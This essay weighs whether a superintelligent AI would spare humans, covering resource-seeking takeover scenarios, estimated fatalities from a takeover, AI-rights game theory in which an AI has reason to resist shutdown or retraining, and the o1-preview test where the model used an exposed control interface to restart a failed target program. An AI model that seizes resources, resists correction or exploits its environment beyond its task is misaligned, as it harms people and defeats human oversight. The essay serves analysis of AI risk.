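In a 2017 Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*, Schmidhuber bases his prediction on where matter and energy are. He writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that the thin layer of life on Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He therefore expects AIs that want to build more machines to put self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond, and to transform the solar system and then, within a few hundred thousand years, the galaxy.

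Schmidhuber has repeated this forecast for years. He told a summit in June 2017 that the expansion would begin this century, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). In July 2024 he said that "almost all AIs will soon be far from Earth", according to Tian's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024).

In the *Falling Walls* essay, Schmidhuber expects most AIs to be drawn to the opportunities in space, but some to stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it. Schmidhuber (2024) also predicted in a November talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, that future AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. But the minority that stayed interested could protect humans only if they were strong enough to stop any of the other AIs from using the Earth.

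Schmidhuber's reasons for not worrying are also not always reasons to think people will be safe. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said he was not worried because the spread of AI through the Milky Way would be wonderful and would take the universe to a higher level of complexity. Even if he is right, that leaves open what would happen to Earth.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview that was online by September 2011, Schmidhuber said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because users will give AIs many different goals, some of which conflict with human goals. He expected physical resources to then help determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe us out, he answered, "Low for the next few months."

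Competition among AIs makes it less likely that they would all leave Earth alone. An AI that took a planet the others had passed by would grow faster as a result. Only one AI would have to take Earth, just as only one would have to break an agreement to keep humans in a zoo.

### Why ants survive us

Schmidhuber's comparison with ants illustrates indifference well. Someone laying a patio doesn't hate the ants underneath it, but doesn't consider their interests either. Ants as a whole still do well, but for reasons that might not apply to humans.

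People who keep the planet habitable for themselves also keep it habitable for ants, because both depend on plants, breathable air and mild temperatures. A computer needs electricity and cooling but not oxygen, which corrodes its metal parts. An AI that arranged the planet to suit its machines would have no reason of its own to keep the air breathable.

Ants can also live in the small spaces that people leave, such as roadside verges, and when a builder pours concrete over one nest, queens from other nests soon start new ones nearby. Humans are larger and reproduce more slowly, and eight billion of them need an area of farmland bigger than any continent except Asia. They would do much worse than ants in the spaces that a superintelligence left.

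### Death as a side effect

The opposing prediction can be set out in four steps:

1. A superintelligence will have at least one open-ended goal, meaning a goal it can always serve a little better.
2. Matter and energy help with almost any open-ended goal.
3. Earth is the nearest supply of both.
4. An indifferent AI gives no weight to the humans who depend on that supply.

An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, which would require metal, power and somewhere to release heat. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the most likely outcome is that a smarter-than-human AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". People would die as a side effect, much as beetles do when engineers flood a valley to make a reservoir.

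Step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 4 is the definition of indifference. Step 1 is more doubtful. Many people stop working once they have enough money, and an AI might similarly settle for a few power stations.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI, because companies want systems that can cure cancer and an easygoing one won't. If one company stopped at an easygoing AI, he argues, a competitor would carry on.

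He also gives two technical reasons. The first is that training might leave an AI with a hundred different goals, and only one of them has to be open-ended for the AI always to want a little more energy. If each goal independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. The second is that an AI satisfied with "good enough" might still build a more ambitious successor, because delegating the work would save it effort.

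Yudkowsky's evidence from real systems is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The testers asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can make a model persistent, but much weaker evidence for step 1, because the task had a clear end, and persistence in finishing such a task doesn't imply that a model would keep going afterward.

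### Earth's share of the sunlight

Both sides accept that Earth receives very little of the Sun's energy. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of that light with an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. So Earth's share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

Schmidhuber is right that "less than a billionth" of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Earth's radius is about 6.37 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 149.6 billion metres, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion.

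An AI could capture all the Sun's energy by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson shell. The collectors would give off waste heat as infrared, so if Earth were outside the shell, it would still receive some warmth but almost no light that plants could use. To spare Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to pass through.

Optimists take the figure to mean that the AI would give up less than half a billionth of its energy income by leaving the gap. The same share of a £40,000 annual household income is less than two thousandths of a penny, and it seems strange that anyone would kill eight billion people to save that amount.

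Yudkowsky replies with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he won't send $77 to everyone who points out that he would hardly miss it. He could spend $77 on something he wanted, but Yudkowsky's point is that this would depend almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on his wealth.

A completely indifferent AI would not leave a gap in its shell of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, even if the gap meant losing very little energy. The collectors that would block Earth's sunlight take about as many resources to build as the ones next to them and gather as much energy, so if the neighbouring collectors are worth building, these are too. An AI would leave a gap there only if something about Earth mattered to it.

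The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion doesn't support Schmidhuber's prediction by itself. An AI would leave the gap only if it were willing to give up at least that fraction of its energy for humanity's sake. Willingness to give up a billionth would be enough, but an AI that would give up nothing would close the gap.

### What the sunlight figure leaves out

The calculation covers energy but not matter. Earth would be much more valuable to an AI that wanted rock and metal, since it makes up about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber places the first factories, has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. An AI might well start with asteroids because their weak gravity makes them easier to mine. But once it had a Dyson shell, the Sun would supply enough energy to pull the whole Earth apart in roughly a week.

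An AI might also want the Sun for its material. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the physical limit on how fast a computer can run depends on its mass and energy. If the AI took the Sun apart, it couldn't spare Earth by leaving a gap in a shell for sunlight. It would have to provide light some other way or let the planet freeze.

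Providing for people directly would take little energy, though. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone alive, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure counts only the energy in people's food. Crops store at most around 1% of the light that falls on them, so growing the food would take at least around 100 times as much sunlight, but 100 times as much would still be only about a two-thousandth of what reaches Earth.

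Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that an AI that cared about humans wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. The figure also implies that an AI that cared only slightly, and wanted to keep humans alive with as few resources as possible, would put them in some sort of enclosure, feed them and use the rest of the Earth for something else.

### The argument from slight concern

Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life that originated on Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI would quite possibly care about humans a little, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He also thought that keeping Earth livable while the AI built up its industry would delay it by more like a month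 than a year.

Christiano bases his idea of slight concern on how people treat weaker creatures. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* quotes his estimate that humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. A millionth is about 2,200 times the share of the sun's output that reaches Earth. Christiano says people kill cows because killing them is useful, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. If an AI picked up even a little of this attitude from humans, it would leave a gap in the shell around the sun so that light could reach Earth.

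The cows also show how limited this protection is. Someone who would give up only a millionth of their resources to spare a cow will still kill it for any use worth more to them than that, including beef. Humans would be safe from an AI with the same attitude only while sparing them took very little of its resources. A month's delay to spare them would be trivial for an AI that has half the galaxy and no competitors, but an AI whose rivals double their factories every month would end up half their size.

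Even where sparing humans would take few resources, how much an AI with slight concern for them would do depends on how slight that concern is. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts. That is less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but nearly 500 times the energy in everyone's food. An AI that devoted only that much to humans could therefore keep them alive, but couldn't also leave Earth its sunlight. If it controlled 500 stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would be enough for both.

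### Caring slightly about the wrong thing

Soares grants Christiano that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts the AI's concern would take that form. "Weak agents" might include ants, companies and chatbots as well as people. Someone's preferences might mean what she wants today or what she would want after the AI had spent an hour talking to her. Many versions of slight concern that sound kind would turn out badly for humans.

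A related objection is that an AI with many slight preferences would have several about Earth, and keeping it as it is would be only one of them. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives examples such as saving the ecosystem, making the planet beautiful or curing cancer. An AI could achieve any of these by a method that killed everyone, such as ending cancer by leaving nobody alive to have it.

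The same comment disputes that an AI that cares a little about humans would devote a little of its resources to them. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random, favouring whatever it values more, and would choose to preserve Earth one time in ten. If it chose once for each of a million planets, about 100,000 would survive. But humans have only one Earth, and a long construction project gives the AI many chances to reconsider. If Earth survived only when the AI chose to preserve it five times in a row, its chance would be one in 100,000. This problem arises if the AI's concern for humans works like a passing impulse, but not if the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them and sticks to it.

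Slight concern is also unlikely to arise by pure chance. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's fortune would buy fewer than three billion random things at $77 each, and there are far more possible things than that. Christiano relies instead on AIs having something in common with people, who already show this kind of concern. But further training might remove that concern, just as it might remove any curiosity AIs picked up from human writing.

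Even people who argue that an AI might care slightly about humans don't think this would make an AI takeover safe. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that AIs misaligned enough to take over might still care a bit about keeping humans alive. But he adds that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, and that some AIs might actively want people dead. He calls the subject very speculative, and says that expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90% shouldn't much change what anyone does about the risk.

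*1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, a discussion of the same question, includes a longer list of ways people might die. For example, AIs that each cared a little might fail to coordinate, or preserving humans might take surprisingly many resources. The contributor who compiled the list thinks that incidental killing by an AI that doesn't care at all accounts for less than half of the danger.

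### Whether an AI could afford to ignore us

Humans also differ from ants in that they could build a competitor to the AI. They would already have built one superintelligence and might build a second, so an AI that was indifferent to whether people were happy could still have to pay attention to what they were doing.

Soares argues in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking humans apart for materials would be much easier than building a surveillance system that could catch every attempt to make a rival superintelligence, especially since the people being watched would be trying to defeat it.

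How much an AI should worry about a rival depends on the length of its head start. Suppose its industry doubles every year, and people launch a second AI that grows at the same rate. If the second AI starts two months later, it will always be about 89% as large as the first. If it starts ten years later, it will be about a thousandth as large. But even that smaller rival would use roughly a thousandth as much energy and material as the first AI, and that fraction is about two million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Letting people do as they liked could therefore take far more from an AI than letting sunlight through to Earth.

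The danger to humans would be greatest early on, when the AI's lead was small, all its computers were on Earth, and people might still be able to switch it off. To reach space, Schmidhuber's AIs would first have to build mines, factories and rockets on Earth, where people might object.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that quiet, accidental extinction is unlikely because humans would fight back. An expanding industry could kill them incidentally only if they had lost all their power almost at once. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. These are one person's guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because people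 who could see factories spreading towards them would resist.

If there were trillions of competing AIs, as Schmidhuber pictures, one more built by humans would hardly matter, and the others would not need to guard against it. But having so many AIs would also make it more likely that at least one of them wanted the Earth.

An AI could also deal with the threat without killing anyone, by confiscating advanced computer chips and shutting down the few factories able to make them. That would take far less effort than watching eight billion people. Killing everyone might still take slightly less effort, but Christiano doubts that an AI would do it for so small a difference, because it would have to care too little about humans to accept the extra work.

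Disarmed people might then survive for as long as the AI had no other use for the planet. If it found one, they could no longer build a rival AI, which would have been their best means of resisting.

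## Whether humans and AI could coexist because each gains from the other

An AI that profited from people would have a reason to keep them alive even if it didn't care about them and had nothing left to learn about them. Mutual advantage could therefore outlast mutual curiosity, which would end when humans stopped having ideas that were new to the AI. But mutual advantage protects people only if the AI gains more by dealing with them than by taking what they have, and people must also see dealing with the AI as better than taking what it has.

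### Five chips for a meal

Suppose an AI wants computer chips and has also agreed to supply a hospital with meals. In an hour, the AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 meals, while a human cook can make one chip or one meal. The AI is far better at both jobs, so it might seem to have no use for the cook.

But whenever the AI makes a meal, it gives up the 10 chips it could have made in that time, while the cook gives up only one. Because she gives up less to make a meal, economists say she has a comparative advantage in meals. If the AI buys a meal from her for five chips, it can make 10 chips in the time it saves, so it gains five. She earns five chips in an hour when she could have made one, so she gains four. Both gain at any price between one and 10 chips.

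In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. While its chips are steering a repair robot, they aren't finding primes, so the AI might give people a vaccine formula in exchange for maintaining its servers. They add that a more capable AI generally gives up more when it does a menial job itself, which would make human help more valuable to it.

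### Whether trade covers a person's keep

The cook also needs food, water and somewhere to live. Suppose the resources that keep her alive for an hour would yield 20 chips if the AI's machines used them instead. The AI gains five chips an hour by trading with her, but it would gain 20 by taking those resources. Lowering her price wouldn't save her, because the AI would gain only 10 even if she cooked for nothing.

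The AI could cook two meals in the 72 seconds it takes to make twenty chips. It can therefore get two meals from the resources the cook uses to make one. Comparative advantage compares what each side gives up by spending an hour on one task instead of another, but this objection compares what each can make from the same resources, and the AI can make more.

A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily be better for her. If the AI became 10 times faster at both jobs, a meal would still cost it 10 chips, but her resources would now yield 200 chips. If it became 10 times faster only at making chips, a meal would cost it 100 chips and her work would be worth more, as Salib and Goldstein say, but her resources would still yield 200 chips.

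Farm horses went through something similar when tractors arrived. Horses could still plough, but farmers had to feed them every day and could grow wheat on their pasture instead.

Salib and Goldstein accept the point for an AI that is short of energy, which would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live. Such an AI could pay people in energy and food, of which it would have a surplus.

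That could describe the early years, since a chip factory takes years to build and an AI might have spare electricity in the meantime. But an AI with an open-ended goal would use the spare electricity to make more chips until electricity ran short again. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but an AI with an open-ended goal would make more chips until that supply ran short too.

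For a superintelligence to gain from feeding a person, that person would have to do more useful work than computer chips powered by the same sunlight. By a rough calculation, growing one person's food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would supply 2,000 watts, enough to run nearly three of Nvidia's H100 chips at 700 watts each. Many people do more useful work today than three H100s could, but a superintelligence might get far more out of the chips.

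People could also live off what they own instead of working, for example by leasing spare land to an AI. Salib and Goldstein say that trade in resources alone would last only until the resources had moved to whoever valued them most. A lease can provide rent indefinitely, but only while the AI respects the owner's title to the land.

### Trade with ants

People who expect an AI to take what it wants often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that ants could do many useful things for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, looking for leaks behind walls, or leaving people's kitchens.

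She also estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Human cleaners in America charge around $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she expects on the floor of a small cafeteria.

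Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what needs cleaning or offer it sugar in return, and an ant may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, so the comparison fails because the main obstacle to trading with ants would be absent.

Grace is right that a weak creature can have something to sell, and that killing it doesn't provide its labour. But one species can benefit from another without a shared language, although language allows the weaker one to negotiate. Her own list includes using ants against crop pests, which needs no conversation and which farmers have done since about AD 400.

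Language also makes threats possible. Grace's example of a simple bargain, "go over there and we won't kill you", would be useful to both sides, but a protection racket makes the same kind of offer. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used threats to make them work instead of paying them. If people could talk to ants, they might likewise threaten to flood the nest instead of paying $5 a day.

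Partial understanding would limit what the weaker side could buy. In one of Conitzer's stories about humans who serve ants, the humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease to them. A fungus then kills colonies that the humans know how to protect. In another, a council of humans gives up asking the ants what they want and tries to work it out from their behaviour. Such ants could trade cleaning for sugar, but they couldn't judge an offer of antifungal treatment.

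People would do better than the ants in some cases. A hospital can test whether a vaccine works without understanding how the AI designed it. A contract would be much harder to judge if its main effects appeared 50 years later, or if its terms involved something people had no concept of.

Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. At that point, she says, people would be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because AI may become very powerful before it can do every small job. How long this would last depends partly on how fast AI could build replacements. For example, nobody has a robot that can do everything an ant can, but a superintelligence might design one in an afternoon.

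### Rights that could make peace pay

Even if both sides gain from trade, either may attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages this. An AI is its maker's property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to shut the first AI down or retrain it. The AI has good reason to resist, and if it does, the government will probably side with the company.

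Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game. "Attack" means trying to defeat the other side for good, which includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If one side holds back, the other gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of these numbers.

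A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right would help AIs only by making humans worse off, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

One proposal is to give AIs some of the rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the proposal's model, each side gains three units per deal, so after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

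Trade would restrain humans as well as AIs. A government that shut down an AI would lose any vaccines the AI might have designed later, and an AI company that broke its promises would have to pay damages.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about people, but an AI might be able to replace its trading partners with machines or do without them altogether, which people can rarely do.

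### How patient each side would have to be

Because trade yields its gains gradually and an attack yields them at once, coexistence depends heavily on how the two sides value the future. Let δ be the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A player with δ = 0.9 values 10 units next round as much as 9 units now. A chance that the game will end before the next round also lowers δ.

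In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players face the same choice every round. Let *R* be the reward for cooperating when the other player does too, *T* the temptation payoff for betraying a player who cooperates, and *P* the payoff in each round after cooperation has broken down. A player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

A player who betrays the other gets *T* once and then *P* for ever, which is worth *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

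*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1 (in thousands, as in the table), δ must be at least 0.5 for cooperating to be worth as much as betrayal. At 0.5, both are worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and betrayal 14, so a fairly patient AI would cooperate.

That assumes conflict leaves both sides worse off. If the AI instead expects to win, take over what humans had and get four units a round afterwards, the condition becomes δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2, which is impossible because δ can't be more than 1. If one side expects more than three units a round after a conflict, no amount of patience will keep it peaceful. More patience only increases the advantage of conflict over peace. With δ at 0.9, conflict is worth 41 units to this AI and peace is worth 30. With δ at 0.99, conflict is worth 401 and peace 300.

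The AI that bought the cook's meals was in this position. Trading brought it 5 chips an hour and taking her resources would have brought it 20, so the further ahead it looked, the more it would have gained by taking them.

Unlike in the standard model, an attack in Salib and Goldstein's model ends the game with a single lump-sum payoff. This may make trade look better than it is, because a victorious AI could keep using humanity's land and power stations every year. If it gained more from these than from trade, the 5,000 units would be far too low a value for victory.

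They also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation won. But endless trade at three units a round is worth only 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor per round. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however many rounds there are. If the two sides traded every day, a δ of 0.9994 would mean valuing gains a year away at about 80% of today's, which doesn't take unusual patience. If they traded once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.

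### Where the peace could break down

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 units no matter when it attacks, so it loses everything it earned by trading. In a three-round example in the article's appendix, trade gives each side four units a round and a one-sided attack gives the attacker 10. An AI that traded twice, kept its eight units and then attacked would have 18, compared with 12 from trading in all three rounds. Attacking looks like a mistake if the AI loses its earlier gains and ends up with only 10.

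If an attacker can keep what it has already earned, only the trade it still expects gives it a reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed last round. If everyone could see that human work would be worthless to AI by, say, 2060, the AI would have little reason not to attack in 2059. People would know this and might attack in 2058, and the AI might try to attack before they did.

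Trade could hasten the day when an AI no longer needs humans, because the AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would add to the danger if an AI used them to grow so strong that it no longer needed or feared people. For such an AI, they say, granting or withholding rights makes no difference: "We are dead either way." They would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, and would severely punish attempts to gain power even if nobody had been hurt. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. These measures all require humans to stay strong enough to enforce the rules.

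Salib and Goldstein's proposal works best for AIs that are strong enough to threaten humanity but would still gain more from trading with it. There may be few such AIs, or none. An AI needs factories and power stations, and while it depends on people to run them, it may be too dependent to attack. Once it can run them without people, it may have little left to buy from humans. Salib and Goldstein expect the range of AIs between these two points to be wide, because wars are destructive and even very powerful AIs would have better things to do than menial work. The cook's case shows why having better things to do may not be enough.

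Another weakness is that the model treats humanity as one player. If AIs got property rights, everyone would share the benefit of peace, but the company that had spent billions building an AI would lose control of it. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to give their AIs bank accounts voluntarily, so governments would have to require it. A country that refused could still start the conflict the others were trying to avoid.

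*Beyond Control*, a later essay, takes up their argument and argues that guardrails and duties may be a dangerously unstable way to keep AIs safe unless people also grant AIs rights. It starts from the same payoff table as the original article, so it will be no more convincing to anyone who thinks an AI would do better after a conflict than the table assumes.

But conflict destroys resources, so even unequal sides have something to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting and humans about 5%. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it would leave humans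 with at most 7%. If the AI's chances keep improving, it will want to renegotiate.

### Predictable partners

Being predictable might make humans boring, but it could make them better partners by making an AI more confident about what they will do. Each side's confidence about the other matters because, in Salib and Goldstein's model, the game has two stable outcomes once AIs have rights. Both sides trade if each expects the other to trade, and both attack if each expects an attack.

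Let *V* be the value of lasting trade and *p* the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is worth *pV* on average, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is at least as good if

*p* ≥ 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

If trade is worth only 5,001 to each side, each has to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace before it makes sense to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. A superintelligence that could predict people well would have less reason to attack them out of fear, provided they did intend to keep the peace. But it might also foresee that voters would elect someone who wanted to shut it down, which could give it a reason to attack.

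People would find it much harder to predict the AI. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs full privacy partly for this reason, since wars are more likely when the two sides misjudge each other's strength. A long record of honoured contracts wouldn't prove that an AI was peaceful, because one that planned to attack once it was strong enough would also honour its contracts until then.

A predictable partner is also easier to exploit. The cook would accept any price above one chip, and she doesn't know that the AI would pay almost 10. If the AI knows her minimum, it can offer her 1.1 chips and keep 8.9 of the nine chips that the trade creates. Both still gain, so the AI still has a reason to deal with her, but she gains very little. Businesses already exploit their customers' predictability in a similar way. A gym can sell annual memberships cheaply in January because it expects most of the new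 members to stop coming by March.

Competition between AIs would help the cook. If a second AI offered her two chips, the first would have to offer more, and the price could rise towards 10. She might also gain by always refusing offers below four chips, even when she needed the money, because an AI that knew this would offer her four. But that works only if the AI can't buy the same meal from somebody else, so the other cooks would have to refuse low offers too.

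A good predictor could also tell a real threat to strike from a bluff. People can bluff successfully today because the other side isn't sure what they will do. Against a superintelligence, they could lose that advantage and still be unable to tell whether it was bluffing.

### Lovelock's cool Earth

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life on Earth regulates the planet's climate, thought humans and machines would have a common interest other than trade. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he forecast that AI systems would develop into electronic beings that designed and built themselves. He called them cyborgs, though they would have no human parts. They will need us and the rest of the living world, "initially at least", to keep the Earth cool, according to an extract in Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). Lovelock therefore thought humans and machines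 would not go to war. "We need each other," he wrote, as quoted in *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*.

The Sun has been getting brighter for billions of years, but in Lovelock's theory, life has kept temperatures steady by changing the air, land and sea. The NZ Herald recounts his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because the tree evaporates water.

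This gives a machine a reason to protect forests and marine plants, but not people. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, and that the cyborgs would have to join them in keeping the planet cool. But he expected cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, so it is hard to see what human intelligence would add. He also wrote in the book that electronic life "alone" could guide the Earth through the astronomical crises ahead.

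People may also threaten the cool Earth that machines are said to need, so an AI that wanted to protect rainforests might start by keeping people out of them. According to Discover, life should be able to offset the brightening of the Sun for about another billion years, but humans could upset the system long before then.

An AI would not have to depend on plants for long, either. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to preserve living things and probably to use other kinds of geoengineering to cool the planet, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. If the engineering worked well enough, they could do without the forests. An AI could also cool its own machines, as data centres do now, and let the rest of the planet warm. Or it might prefer an Earth far too cold for farming, since computers are easier to cool in cold air.

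AIs that left for space, as Schmidhuber expects, would stop caring about the Earth's temperature. Sunlight in the asteroid belt is so weak that a dark rock settles at around −100°C even without trees to cool it. Lovelock's argument is therefore strongest for machines stuck on Earth that can't yet control its climate, which is probably what he meant by "initially".

Even during that period, he didn't expect people to deal with the machines as equals. He found negotiations "almost impossible to imagine", because cyborgs would think so much faster that humans would seem to them as slow as plants. He thought they might put live humans on display, as Kew Gardens does with plants, and he compared our future position to a much-loved pet's. But people keep pets that aren't useful because they are fond of them, and a shared need for a cool planet would give machines no reason to be fond of us.
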